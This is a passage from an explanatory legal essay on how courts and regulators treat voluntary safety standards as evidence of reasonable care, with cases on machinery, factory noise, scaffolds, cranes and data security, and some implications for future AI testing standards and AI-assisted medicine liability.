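The same kind of inquiry can count against a standard. Hurwitz and Lu report that in *Fayerweather v. Menard* (Wisconsin, 2003), the court described ANSI standards as being for "voluntary use" and noted evidence that raised doubts about whether the committee's members reflected a broad cross-section of interests. A lawyer challenging a standard can therefore ask who sat on the committee, who paid them, and what happened to the objections.

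A good standard-setting procedure is only indirect evidence that the standard itself is good. It gives people with different interests a chance to object and requires someone to answer them. But an engineer still has to measure hands to establish that a guard with a 20-millimeter opening keeps them out. With a new AI test, nobody has much experience of what works, so even a balanced committee may be guessing when it votes.

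### Whom it addresses

Many safety rules apply to employers, but injured workers usually can't sue their employer in negligence because workers' compensation replaces that claim. They often want to use these rules against the manufacturer of a machine instead, and courts disagree about whether that is fair.

Hansen had tried to use federal and Oregon workplace safety rules as well as the ANSI standards. The trial judge excluded the workplace rules because they applied only to employers. The Supreme Court of Oregon held that this was wrong and ordered a new trial. The manufacturer had designed its sander for workplaces where the rules applied, so they were relevant for the same reason as the ANSI standards, even though neither bound the manufacturer.

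Hurwitz and Lu report that a Wisconsin federal court took the opposite view in *Noskowiak v. Bobst* (2005), finding workplace rules irrelevant and misleading in a claim against a manufacturer. In *Almonte v. Averna* (2015), a New York federal court rejected an expert's reliance on workplace rules because nothing showed that they reflected the standard for manufacturers at the time. The court accepted the same expert's analysis under a consensus standard from ASME, a mechanical engineers' association.

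The Oregon approach seems better when a manufacturer knows which rules its customers must follow, since a machine they can't lawfully run as delivered is poorly designed. It is less convincing when the rule concerns something only the employer controls, such as worker training. Hurwitz and Lu expect many disputes of this kind over AI. One company may train a model, a second may build an application on it, and a third may use the application, so a standard written for one of them may not fit the others.

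### The judge as gatekeeper

A standard usually reaches the jury through an expert, so excluding the expert may also exclude the standard. In federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. The expert must have suitable knowledge, training or experience, and the testimony must help the jury. The testimony must also rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and the expert must have applied those methods reliably to the case. The side that calls the expert must show the judge that all these requirements are met.

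In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told trial judges to act as gatekeepers and suggested four things for them to consider:

- whether anyone can test the expert's theory or technique, and has done so
- whether it has been through peer review and publication
- its known or potential rate of error
- whether experts in the field generally accept it

The Supreme Court later extended this duty to engineers and other technical experts. Judges don't have to apply all four factors, and they have considerable freedom to choose others.

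An expert who uses a published test method has some advantages under *Daubert*. Other engineers can repeat the test, and a consensus standard is at least some sign of acceptance in the field. The error rate may be harder to establish, because a committee can agree on how to run a test without anyone knowing how often it passes a dangerous product. This could be a particular problem for tests of AI models.

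An expert who cites a standard also has to apply it. Hurwitz and Lu cite *Milanowicz v. Raymond* (2001), in which a New Jersey federal court excluded an expert who had listed the applicable standards in his report but never applied them. They also cite several decisions in which courts let experts testify even though they had ignored the standards. The other side could point out the omission, and the jury could decide how much it mattered.

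Some courts sound stricter than others about admitting expert opinions. In *Bhoodai*, the Middle District of Georgia quoted earlier decisions that call for an "exacting analysis" of an expert's foundations. In *Sappington*, the Eighth Circuit described Rule 702 as a rule of admission more than exclusion, and said that a judge should exclude an opinion only if it is so unsupported that it cannot help the jury.

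The difference affected the Sappington family's case. Besides Blundell, they had hired Bryan Johnson, who loaded the newer Skyjack model with 205 pounds, raised it to 26 feet and drove it off a platform seven inches high. It stayed upright every time. The trial judge excluded his results, partly because he had tested the wrong lift. The Eighth Circuit said the judge had misunderstood the family's argument. They claimed that Skyjack should have sold the newer design in the first place, so Johnson had tested the right one.

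### Evidence that could mislead

Even if a standard is relevant and the expert is reliable, a judge can exclude the standard under Rule 403 when the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as evidence. The usual concern is that a standard looks official. A juror who sees a numbered document from a national institute may assume that it is the law and that the only question left is whether the defendant followed it.

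Hurwitz and Lu give an example from Ohio, *Whyte v. Stanley Works*. A toolmaker wanted to use an ASME standard on hammers to show that the injured person had misused one in an unforeseeable way. The court excluded the standard because jurors might have thought that it bound the user, when it was only private advice.

Instead of excluding a standard, a judge can admit it and tell jurors what they may and may not use it for. Hurwitz and Lu compare the problem to the arrival of X-rays in the 1890s, when doctors objected that juries would give the pictures too much weight. Courts admitted them anyway, as early as 1897, and came to require an expert to explain what they showed. Instructions and expert explanations probably work less well for a standard than for an X-ray, because jurors must remember the fine distinction between evidence of reasonable care and a definition of it.

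### Why the early rulings matter so much

These rulings often come before the trial, and they can end the case. In *Sappington* the trial judge excluded both experts, decided that the family could not prove its claim without them, and granted summary judgment, so the defendants won without a trial. The Eighth Circuit reversed the summary judgment as well. It noted that Missouri law does not require expert testimony to prove a strict liability claim, so the family could rely on other evidence that a more stable lift was possible in 1995.

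Plaintiffs in an AI case would rarely have that option. A juror can picture a lift tipping into a hole, but needs an expert to explain what a safety test would have found in a model and whether a competent developer would have run it. If the judge excludes that expert, there may be nothing left for the jury to decide. Otherwise, the defendant faces an uncertain trial and has more reason to settle.

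Appeals courts reverse a ruling on evidence only for an abuse of discretion, so two trial judges can treat the same standard differently and both rulings can stand. The Court of Appeals of Mississippi accepted that there was a reasonable argument for admitting the 1975 standard on circuit breakers, since the plaintiffs had already disclosed the same wording in a later edition, but it upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the standard.

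## What following or ignoring a standard proves

Once a standard is in evidence, the judge must tell jurors how they may use it. New Mexico judges read an official instruction that appears in NMOneSource's *Ordinary care; evidence*. Under it, a defendant's compliance with industry customs, standards or codes, or with government rules, "is evidence of ordinary care, but it is not conclusive". The same applies to what suppliers customarily do, so the instruction is close to Hand's rule from the tugboat case.

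California jurors may be told something similar. *The devil is in the details*, Yoka's article for plaintiffs' lawyers, reports that an appeals court approved a jury instruction in *Hansen v. Sunnyside* (1997) about a company that had followed government labeling standards. Under that instruction, compliance "does not preclude imposition of liability for a defective product" and is only some evidence that the warnings were adequate.

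Ignoring a voluntary standard is not conclusive either. The jury may treat the omission as evidence of carelessness, but the company can explain it, perhaps by showing that it took a different precaution that worked as well. But violating a safety statute or regulation can establish breach by itself, under the rule of negligence per se. Under the notes to the New Mexico instruction, following custom does not excuse such a violation.

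Lawyers often call a standard a floor if reasonable care may require more than the standard does, and a ceiling if meeting it is always enough. Under the ordinary rule, a voluntary standard is not a ceiling, and it is only a rough floor because a company that fell below it may still persuade the jury that it was careful.

### Why a violation usually counts for more

Violating a technical standard tends to hurt a defendant more than complying with one helps, because the committees that write standards need broad agreement. That agreement is easier to get for requirements that most of the industry already meets.

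Donohue's (2023) separate opinion in *Sullivan v. Werner Company*, a Pennsylvania case about a scaffold, takes an example from a Minnesota lawsuit between two ladder makers over an ANSI standard for metal ladders. A trade association of ladder manufacturers and suppliers paid for the standard. The committee limited each interest group to a third of the members, but it based the text on current designs, and manufacturers judged their own compliance on an "honor system". The Minnesota court concluded that the committee had not meant its rung-width rule to outlaw a type of ladder that some of its members were already making.

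When a standard is easy to meet, failing to meet it is stronger evidence of carelessness than meeting it is of care. Suppose there are 100 careful companies and 100 careless ones, and that 90 of the careful ones and 60 of the careless ones meet the standard. Of the 150 that comply, 90 (60%) are careful, which is not much higher than the 50% a juror would have guessed without any evidence. Of the 50 that don't comply, 40 (80%) are careless.

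A very demanding standard has the opposite effect. Suppose only 30 careful companies and 5 careless ones meet it. Compliance is then strong evidence of care, because 30 of the 35 compliant companies (86%) are careful. Noncompliance is only weak evidence of carelessness, because 95 of the 165 companies that fall short (58%) are careless. The weight of the evidence therefore depends on how many companies met the standard at the time. If a new AI standard requires much more testing than most developers do, it may help a company that met it more than it hurts one that didn't.

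### Cases in which compliance was enough

A defendant can sometimes win by proving that it complied with a standard. In *Norris v. Excel Industries* (2015), a federal court in western Virginia granted a manufacturer summary judgment because it had proved that it complied with an ANSI standard, according to Primerus (2017), a network of law firms.

Federal courts applying Virginia law use an unusually strict rule. A plaintiff who says that a product was unreasonably dangerous must either show that it violated an industry or government standard or "prove that consumer expectations have risen above such standards" (*Benedict v. Hankook Tire Co*, 2018). The *Benedict* court cited *Norris* as an example of this analysis. The product in *Norris* met the ANSI standard, so the plaintiff needed evidence that consumers had come to expect something safer, and evidently didn't have enough to reach a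 jury.

An expert's suggestion for a safer design may not fill that gap. KPM Law's *Putting the Cart before the Store* describes a federal case in Virginia in which a motorized cart injured a customer at Wal-Mart. The plaintiff's engineer thought a rubber bumper would have been a cheap and effective precaution, but he hadn't considered any industry or government standards or run the sharpness test that UL recommends for edges. The judge excluded his testimony and dismissed the case. The bumper may have been a good idea, but the plaintiff's only evidence that a cart without it was dangerous was one engineer's opinion.

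Some courts also accept meeting a legal minimum as reasonable care in an ordinary case. Yoka cites *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993), in which California's highest court held that the maker of a nonprescription drug was not liable for printing its warnings only in English. State and federal law required no other language. The court said a judge or jury may accept such a minimum as sufficient if the case involves only the ordinary situation the lawmakers had in mind.

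Compliance is a weaker defense when the people who wrote the rule made no decision about the product in question. In *Buccery v. General Motors* (1976), another of Yoka's cases, the plaintiff said a pickup truck should have had a padded head restraint. The federal standard on head restraints did not apply to that truck, so General Motors had complied without fitting one. The trial judge dismissed the claim, but a California appeals court reversed. An AI company could be in a similar position if its model passed every test in a standard, but none of those tests covered the harm the model caused.

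### Relying on an official code for too long

A company may also follow a standard for years while evidence builds up that the standard permits harm. This happened in British knitting factories and led to the UK Supreme Court case *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011).

In 1972 a British government department published a code of practice on factory noise, prepared by an expert committee. The recommended limit was an average of 90 decibels over an eight-hour day. Employers were to reduce noise above that limit or provide ear protectors. The committee warned in the code that the limit would not remove all risk, because some people's hearing is much more easily damaged than others'.

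Each increase of 3 decibels doubles the sound energy, so a day at 90 decibels delivers about three times as much energy as a day at 85. But years at 85 decibels can still damage some people's hearing. In 1975 ISO published a standard with a formula for predicting hearing loss, and a British standard on the same subject followed in 1976. In December 1982 the work studies department at Pretty Polly, one of the knitting companies, produced a memorandum with figures taken from the ISO standard. They gave the risk of hearing damage, without defining "damage":

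| Daily noise level | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 decibels | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 85 decibels | 3% | 6% | 10% |
| 90 decibels | 10% | 16% | 21% |

Mrs. Baker had started work at another company's factory in 1971, when she was 15. She was exposed to about 85 decibels for 18 years and suffered a slight hearing loss, which the trial judge valued at £5,000, but he ruled against her. He accepted that her employer could not call the risk unforeseeable, since the code disclosed it. But official guidance had described 90 decibels as the maximum acceptable level, factory inspectors concentrated on workplaces above it, and engineers advised their clients to meet it. One engineer agreed that he had been telling companies how to comply with the law and the code, not how to avoid reasonably foreseeable risk to their workers.

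The trial judge decided that an average employer could rely on the code until the late 1980s, when a government consultation made the terms of a new European directive widely known. The directive required employers to make ear protectors available at 85 decibels. He then allowed employers about two years to put a protection program in place, until January 1990, when new regulations came into force. The Court of Appeal thought employers needed only six to nine months to supply ear protectors, and it held that under a factory safety statute Mrs. Baker's employer should have acted by January 1978. It awarded her two-thirds of the £5,000. The Supreme Court restored the trial judge's decision by three votes to two, as UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2011) reports, so Mrs. Baker received no damages.

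An average employer could therefore rely on the code for more than 13 years after the British standard appeared. The argument for this result is that predicting a risk is different from deciding how much of it is acceptable. Lord Mance, who wrote the leading judgment, pointed out that the British standard's risk figures fell gradually, with no obvious cut-off. For a 60-year-old with 40 years' exposure, the added risk was 6% at 86 decibels, 5% at 85 and 4% at 84. Somebody had to choose a limit, but the British standard expressly left that choice open and referred readers to the 1972 code.

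The employers look worse under Hand's formula. If 20 years at 85 decibels carries a 6% risk of an injury worth £5,000, the expected loss is £300 per worker. Ear protectors might well have cost less, although an employer would also have had to persuade people to wear them. English law also weighs risks against precautions, but it gives more protection to an employer who follows an established practice, unless that practice is "clearly bad" or outdated by new knowledge. An American jury given the New Mexico instruction could have found for either side.

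*Baker* would also be of limited help to a company in a fast-moving field. Both sides agreed that knowledge about the risk had hardly changed during the period. The amount of risk people were prepared to accept had changed. Lord Dyson, who voted with Lord Mance on Mrs. Baker's claim, said that following a code will often be a defense, but not if, for example, interested parties had lobbied to weaken the code, everyone in the field had become resigned to the danger, or the code had fallen behind the latest technology and science. An AI testing standard could fall behind in far less than 13 years.

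### Companies that know more than the code requires

The trial judge was harder on two better-informed companies, Pretty Polly and a subsidiary of the textile group Courtaulds. He found that by the start of 1983 both understood the danger below 90 decibels well enough to need to act. With two years to do so, they were in breach from the start of 1985, five years earlier than the average employer. (In the end they owed nothing in these cases, because none of their employees proved that the noise had damaged their hearing.)

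The judge admitted that this looked unfair, because a company could be worse off for having taken noise seriously. Courtaulds had medical officers and a noise committee, and in 1983 its legal department and medical officer recommended ear protectors for anyone exposed to between 85 and 90 decibels. Another employer, Guy Warwick, produced no evidence that anyone there had heard of the 1972 code, and the judge treated it as an average employer.

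Lord Mance thought this was wrong. He would have held a company to a higher standard if its own research had uncovered new facts about the risk. But these companies had the same published information as everyone else and had only taken a stricter view of what to do about it. English judges had said that courts should be slow to blame an employer for "not ploughing a lone furrow", and Lord Mance complained that the trial judge was blaming these employers for ploughing one "but not doing so deeply enough".

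Lord Dyson disagreed, and the trial judge's view prevailed. In his opinion, a company that has concluded that the official limit is no longer acceptable can't keep using it as a defense. This seems fair to the workers, who gain nothing from their employer's better understanding unless the employer acts on it. But it gives cautious lawyers a reason to discourage internal research. English law has the best protection against that, which is to also require companies to keep reasonably up to date, so that ignorance isn't a complete excuse.

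American law can reach the same result. Yoka cites *Hassan v. Ford Motor Co.* (1982), a California decision under which a manufacturer that complies with regulations may still be liable if it knows, or has reason to know, of greater dangers. An AI developer would have trouble relying on the standard tests if its own staff had found a dangerous behavior that those tests miss. Even Lord Mance would probably agree, because the staff would have discovered a new fact.

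### Strict liability and the scaffold case

All of this assumes that the issue is whether the defendant took reasonable care. In a strict liability case, the issue is whether the product was defective, and judges disagree about whether complying with a standard is relevant to that. The disagreement is clearest in the three opinions in *Sullivan v. Werner*.

Michael Sullivan was badly hurt when the platform of a six-foot mobile scaffold collapsed under him. Two spring-loaded pins were supposed to hold it in place, but he said a user could accidentally turn them out of position. The manufacturer's expert was ready to testify that the design met standards from ANSI and from OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency. Sullivan dropped his negligence claim during the trial, and the next day the judge excluded the standards. Yoka says plaintiffs in California also commonly drop negligence claims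 to keep standards out of evidence.

To keep the standards from the jury, a defense lawyer had to cover the ANSI and OSHA stickers on a scaffold the jurors had asked to examine. The jurors also asked whether OSHA inspects every product on the market, and the judge told them not to consider OSHA at all. The jury awarded Sullivan $2.5 million.

In *Sullivan v. Werner Company*, Mundy (2023) wrote the lead opinion upholding the exclusion of evidence that the product complied with standards. Pennsylvania makes the seller of a defective product liable even if the seller took "all possible care", so she reasoned that proof of care is irrelevant. In her view, compliance shows only that some organization would approve of the product, and it distracts jurors from the product itself. A manufacturer can presumably still present the features that made the product compliant. For example, it could prove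 how much weight a pin holds, but not that the pin meets an ANSI standard.

Dissenting in *Sullivan v. Werner Company*, Todd (2023) argued that a jury has to compare the product with a safer alternative, and that widely adopted standards help show whether the alternative was feasible and what it would have cost. She also thought the rule was unfair, because Pennsylvania lets plaintiffs use a *violation* of a standard to show that a product was defective. Relying on a count in a brief from the Product Liability Advisory Council, she said 46 states admit compliance with voluntary industry standards and only Montana shares the lead opinion's approach. Sullivan's lawyers counted differently, acknowledging 14 states whose highest courts allow compliance evidence in some circumstances.

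Only three of the six justices joined the lead opinion, one short of a majority, and two dissented. The sixth, Donohue, voted to uphold the verdict because the manufacturer had never shown the trial judge the standards or explained how they related to the factors the jury had to weigh. She left open whether a manufacturer that did both could use them. Faegre Drinker's *Pennsylvania Stays in a Minority of Two States in Prohibiting Evidence* therefore calls the rule's future uncertain.

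Mundy's distinction between the product and the manufacturer's conduct works better for some standards than others. She said ANSI standards regulate how a manufacturer designs and makes things, but the ladder standard Donohue described includes a minimum rung width, which is a characteristic of the product. Her argument is much stronger for a process standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how an organization should manage its AI work.

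### The pickup and the bicycle helmet

California lets jurors hear about industry practice but limits how they may use it. In *Kim v. Toyota Motor Corp* (Kruger, 2018), a driver lost control of his Toyota Tundra pickup and went off an embankment. He said the truck was defective because it lacked vehicle stability control as standard equipment. The jury heard that no manufacturer at the time included it as standard in pickups, and found for Toyota.

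California's highest court upheld the verdict. Custom was not a defense in itself, because a product can be defective even if it has "precisely the same safety features as other products on the market" (opinion quoted in Lewis Brisbois' *Daily Blast*, 2018). But custom could help the jury decide whether the truck was "as safely designed as it should be" (quoted in Horvitz & Levy's *Supreme Court allows limited defense use of custom-and-practice evidence in products liability*, 2018). If no competitor has fitted a device, the reason may be that it is expensive or impractical. The plaintiff may argue instead that the whole industry has been slow to adopt it.

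This approach applies only when jurors weigh a design's risks against its benefits. A plaintiff in California can instead argue that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and industry standards are then irrelevant. In *Howard v. Omni Hotels* (2012), which Yoka discusses, a hotel guest slipped in a bathtub. Experts on both sides agreed that the tub met the industry's standards, but an appeals court still let his case continue. The consumer test is simpler for the plaintiff, but courts reserve it for products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. This limit might exclude many claims about how an AI developer should have trained or tested a model.

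Compliance had its greatest influence in the Third Circuit's 2011 decision in *Covell v. Bell Sports*. David Covell suffered serious brain injuries when a car hit him while he was cycling, and his parents sued the maker of his helmet. Experts for both sides agreed that the federal helmet regulation was the starting point for any design and that this helmet fully complied with it. According to Justia's *Covell v. Bell Sports, Inc* (2011), the judge told jurors they could consider industry standards and customs, including the regulation, in deciding whether the helmet was defective. The jury found for the manufacturer, and the Third Circuit affirmed.

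In *Covell*, the Third Circuit predicted that Pennsylvania's courts would adopt the Third Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law that brings ideas from negligence into design cases. Under the Restatement, a product that violates a safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risks that the rule was meant to reduce. The jury can consider compliance, but compliance doesn't rule out a defect. Pennsylvania's highest court declined to adopt the Third Restatement in 2014, so *Covell* is no longer a safe guide to that state's law. It is still a useful example of how persuasive compliance can be when the rule is detailed and mandatory and both sides' experts treat it as the starting point.

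### Punitive damages

A jury can sometimes award punitive damages on top of compensation, to punish the defendant and deter others. The plaintiff must prove more than ordinary carelessness, usually something like malice or a conscious disregard for other people's safety. A company that followed a recognized standard can argue that it was trying to be safe, even if the jury decides the standard was inadequate.

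That argument is weaker if the company knew the standard was inadequate. Courtaulds, for example, had opposed a stricter European noise limit because of the expense, without claiming that noise between 85 and 90 decibels was harmless. A record like that would help an American plaintiff seeking punitive damages.

Seeking punitive damages can also hurt the plaintiff's case. Yoka warns that courts often admit industry and government standards more freely when plaintiffs seek these damages, and describes the choice as one of risk and reward. A plaintiff who dropped a negligence claim to keep evidence of compliance from the jury might make it admissible again by seeking punitive damages, because that claim puts the company's state of mind at issue.

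### How mock jurors judge accepted practice

Real jurors rarely explain their verdicts, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases. Most of the relevant experiments are about doctors. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2020) reports an online experiment with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 people. Participants read about a physician who received advice from an AI system to provide either standard or nonstandard care. The physician either accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants then judged whether the physician should be liable.

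In one experiment, physicians who accepted an AI's advice to give standard care faced less risk of liability than those who rejected it. But physicians who rejected nonstandard advice and gave standard care got no similar protection. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* explains that the researchers called this pattern "follow both" because people considered both whether the treatment was standard and whether the physician had followed the AI. When researchers repeated the experiment in a civil-law country, they found the same pattern, including among physician participants, who were much more lenient overall.

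These participants gave accepted practice less weight than malpractice law does. Under that law, a doctor who provides customary care is normally not negligent, but no judge told the participants this. They also read a short description instead of hearing rival experts, and did not have to agree with other jurors. The experiment is better evidence of the intuitions people bring to court than of how many physicians would win.

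Later studies suggest that jurors also care about how a professional used a tool and how accurate the tool was. Medicine@Brown (2025) describes an experiment in which mock jurors were harder on a radiologist who missed a brain bleed if an AI system had spotted it. If the AI had missed it too, half the jurors sided with the patient. That fell to a third when they learned the system's false omission rate, the share of its "all clear" results that are wrong.

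Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a further experiment, published in *Nature Health* in 2026 by researchers from Brown, Seton Hall and Penn State. In the case given to mock jurors, a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, and the patient was then given a drug that made the bleeding worse. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), fewer jurors sided with the patient when the radiologist had followed the more careful procedure, an AI-assisted double read of the scan instead of a single read, even though the outcome was just as bad.

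An AI developer might get similar credit for following a thorough testing procedure, though jurors may feel less sympathy for a company than for a doctor. The finding about error rates may be more useful, because a developer that can say how often a safety test misses a dangerous model gives jurors a reason to believe that a careful company could have missed the one at issue.

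## Voluntary standards in cybersecurity, workplace safety and car software

Government agencies also have to decide whether companies were careful enough, and they often turn to voluntary standards before any injured person's lawyer does. One of the clearest early examples involves a scrap yard.

### The crane at Betten Processing

On March 2, 1973, a crane operator in Green Bay, Wisconsin, left his machine for about 15 minutes to pay his employer's laundry bill. The crane had a 60-foot boom and a 4,300-pound magnet. He kept the engine running because it was hard to restart in the cold, and he rested the magnet on a six-foot pile of scrap because wet ground might have shorted it out. While he was away, the boom swung around and the magnet hit the cab of a truck, killing the driver.

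The federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, cited the employer under the general duty clause. The clause, part of a 1970 law, requires employers to remove "recognized hazards" that are killing or seriously injuring their workers, or are likely to. To show that the hazard was recognized, the government relied heavily on a 1968 ANSI crane code that required operators to stop the engine before leaving a crane unattended. OSHA had already made the code binding on construction sites, but not in the scrap business.

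The judge who first heard the case gave the code little or no weight. He worried about letting in "every phantom standard from whatever source". The government appealed to the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which decides disputes over OSHA's citations. In *Betten Processing Corporation* (1975), all three commissioners ruled for the employer but disagreed about the code.

Commissioner Cleary thought the ANSI crane code proved that the industry recognized the hazard. He reasoned that the code was meant partly to guide people who use cranes, and that an employer's ignorance of it didn't matter because the test is what the industry knows. Chairman Moran called this view "patent nonsense". He pointed out that other ANSI standards banned ice in drinking water and required separate retiring rooms for women, and that ignoring them endangered nobody. Commissioner Van Namee took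 a middle position and would admit an ANSI standard as evidence, with its weight depending on the case. He also found that none of the three trade associations for scrap processors had helped write this one.

Two of the three therefore accepted that a voluntary standard could be evidence of a recognized hazard, but only Cleary thought that this one was enough. The government lost because it had not shown that an idling engine was likely to kill anyone. Several witnesses blamed the raised magnet, which could have slipped off the pile and swung the boom even with the engine off. The same ANSI code addressed that danger by requiring operators to lower the boom or fasten it securely. Cleary quoted this rule in a footnote, but the government had not accused the employer of breaking it, and may have lost because it relied on the wrong part of the code.

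The code had much more force on a construction site, where OSHA had adopted it, than at the scrap yard, where the government could not win a case about a death. In OSHRC's *Martin Iron Works, Inc*, an employer had carried out inspections like those in the code but had kept no records of them. The commission found a violation because the records were missing, although it thought no penalty was appropriate.

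### How OSHA uses private standards now

OSHA's *Field Operations Manual*, which tells inspectors how to build a case, gives weight to the point Van Namee raised. If the employer's industry took part in the committee that drafted a consensus standard, its participation can establish that the industry recognized the hazard. Otherwise, inspectors should normally use the standard only to corroborate other evidence. The manual adds that a preamble discussing the hazard may be better evidence than the standard's requirements.

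Inspectors may also use a private standard to show that a hazard is serious or that a remedy is feasible, but they cannot enforce it as if it were an OSHA rule. The manual gives the example of an ANSI standard on hydrogen sulfide, a poisonous gas, which recommends installing ventilation and preventing the buildup of material that produces the gas. An inspector can cite an employer for exposing workers to the gas and use the standard to show that remedies exist. The inspector should not cite the employer for failing to install ventilation, because the employer may choose any method that works.

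This is a sensible way to use a standard when there are several good solutions, but it gives employers less certainty, because installing the recommended fan is no defense if workers are still breathing the gas.

Under the manual, an employer's own knowledge can also prove that a hazard was recognized. Inspectors look for evidence of that knowledge in memos, safety rules and records of near misses. A company's own paperwork can therefore show that it recognized a hazard its industry had ignored. The better-informed British knitting companies were in a similar position over factory noise.

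### Wyndham and the price of a password

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, has been the main federal enforcer in cybersecurity. The law it enforces prohibits "unfair" business practices and has no provisions specific to computers. A practice can be unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and if its benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury. In 2005 the agency began applying the law to companies with weak data security. Nearly all of them settled, so for years courts had little chance to rule on the agency's use of the law.

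The hotel company Wyndham contested the FTC's case against it. Hackers had broken into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and stolen payment card information from over 619,000 consumers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. According to the FTC, Wyndham let hotels store card details in readable text and connect to its network while default passwords still worked. At least one hotel used "micros", the name of the software's developer, as both user ID and password.

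In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), Wyndham argued that nobody had told it which security measures the law required. The Third Circuit rejected this argument. Because Wyndham insisted that the FTC had never issued an interpretation of the law that deserved a court's deference, the judges held that it was entitled only to fair notice of what the statute meant. The statute called for a cost-benefit analysis that considers the probability and size of the harm at a given level of security, and what stronger security would cost consumers.

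This is close to Hand's formula, except that Hand's B was the burden on the party who could take the precaution, while the Third Circuit referred to costs that reach consumers, perhaps through higher prices. The distinction matters little in a case about default passwords, which cost almost nothing to change. The court accepted that there would be borderline cases, but said that companies have no right to a rule that removes "all close calls". In its view, it should have been "painfully clear" to Wyndham after the second attack that a court might find the company's security inadequate.

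The court also cited voluntary guidance, a 2007 FTC guidebook for businesses with a checklist for a sound data security plan. The guidebook recommended firewalls, strong passwords and a plan for responding to breaches, and warned that hackers try default passwords early. Although it did not describe any of this as a legal requirement, the court said it could have helped Wyndham see in advance that its practices might fail the test.

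The judges also compared the FTC's complaint against Wyndham with its 2006 complaint against a payment processor, CardSystems Solutions, and found five similar allegations. They found the FTC's settlements less persuasive, because these contained no admission of liability and mostly concerned the company's future conduct. They acknowledged that it might be unfair to expect businesses in 2008 to have read such documents. When they asked how a company would have known to look, the FTC's lawyer said that a careful general counsel pays attention to what the agency is doing.

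The court was deciding only whether the case could continue, so it assumed the FTC's allegations were true and did not rule on whether Wyndham's security was unreasonable. Wyndham settled that December under a government order that required annual audits against the payment card industry's private data security standard.

### LabMD and an order nobody could enforce

LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory, had more success. In about 2005 someone, probably the billing manager, installed the music-sharing program LimeWire on the manager's work computer, against company policy. The program exposed a 1,718-page file with personal details of 9,300 people, including Social Security numbers and codes for laboratory tests. Tiversa, a data security company, downloaded the file and tried to sell LabMD its services, falsely claiming that the file had spread and that others were searching for it. After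 LabMD refused, Tiversa arranged for the FTC to get a copy.

The FTC accused LabMD, a laboratory, of seven broad failures, such as not training employees adequately and not testing its network for weaknesses. An administrative judge dismissed the case because the agency had not proved that anyone suffered or was likely to suffer substantial injury. The FTC's commissioners overruled him and ordered LabMD to set up a security program "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. The order was to last at least 20 years, although LabMD had already stopped operating.

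In *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit concluded that the FTC's idea of reasonable security came from the common law of negligence. The court assumed, without deciding, that a company could violate the FTC's statute by negligently failing to protect data. But it threw out the FTC's order against LabMD because the order did not tell the company to stop doing anything in particular.

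The court imagined the FTC trying to enforce the order. The agency would tell a judge that LabMD's program lacked some measure, *x*, and its expert would testify that any reasonable program must include *x*. LabMD would call an equally qualified expert who disagreed. The judge could not determine from the order which expert was right. If the judge required *x* anyway, the FTC could return to ask for *y* and then *z*, and the court would end up managing the company's computer security.

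Juries often decide between experts on reasonable care, but a negligence verdict compensates people for a past injury. A company that disobeyed an FTC order at the time faced penalties of up to $41,484 a day, and the court thought it unfair to impose them for breaking a command that nobody could understand beforehand.

Lawyers disagreed about how much damage the decision did. Debevoise's *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018) warned that most of the FTC's existing data security settlements had similar wording and so might not be enforceable. Hartzog (2018), a law professor who co-wrote a commentary on the decision, considered it narrow and "far from crippling". The narrower reading seems right, because the court said the FTC could have issued an enforceable order to stop employees from installing unauthorized programs. The agency later made its orders more specific.

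*LabMD* gives regulators a reason to use detailed technical standards. If an order required named measures from a published list, a judge could check whether the company had carried them out. But the company would have to follow the list even if a better method came along during the next 20 years.

### NIST's framework and California's list

NIST published the Cybersecurity Framework in February 2014 in response to a presidential order on protecting critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. The framework organizes security work under five functions (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) rather than listing requirements, and it refers readers to more detailed standards for each function. Any organization can use it to compare its current security with its goals.

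Companies often asked the FTC whether following the NIST Cybersecurity Framework would satisfy the law. In 2016, FTC staff answered that the framework was fully consistent with the agency's approach, and matched its five functions to failures alleged in past cases. For example, the FTC had alleged that Twitter gave almost all its employees administrative control of its system, which goes against the framework's guidance on limiting access. But the staff added that there was "really no such thing as 'complying with the Framework'", because it contains no specific requirements. A company could therefore use the framework to organize its evidence of reasonable care, but not as proof of it.

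California's then attorney general, Kamala Harris, took almost the opposite approach in February 2016. The California Department of Justice's *California Data Breach Report* (2016) relied on 20 Critical Security Controls from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a nonprofit. As quoted in Jones Day's *California Attorney General Releases Data Breach Report* (2016), the report described the controls as a "minimum level of information security" and said that failing to implement every control that applied to an organization's environment "constitutes a lack of reasonable security". Hunton's *California Attorney General Releases Report Defining "Reasonable" Data Security* (2016) linked this statement to the state's information security statute, so the attorney general was using a private list to explain what a law meant.

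The report carried a disclaimer that it was neither legal advice nor state policy, so judges did not have to adopt its reading of the statute. But after a breach, a business that had ignored the controls would be in the awkward position of having to explain why it disagreed with the state's chief law enforcement officer.

A critic writing on JD Supra, a site that publishes lawyers' articles, objected that the attorney general had taken "an aspirational ceiling" and called it a floor. The 20 controls included more than 100 sub-controls, and the critic thought most businesses could not realistically meet them. If so, the statement was wrong, because falling short of such a demanding standard is only weak evidence of carelessness. The words "that apply" reduce the problem, because a small business can argue that many of the controls do not suit its systems. But that argument reopens the dispute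 about what is reasonable, which the list was supposed to settle.

### Credit for health companies that follow guidance

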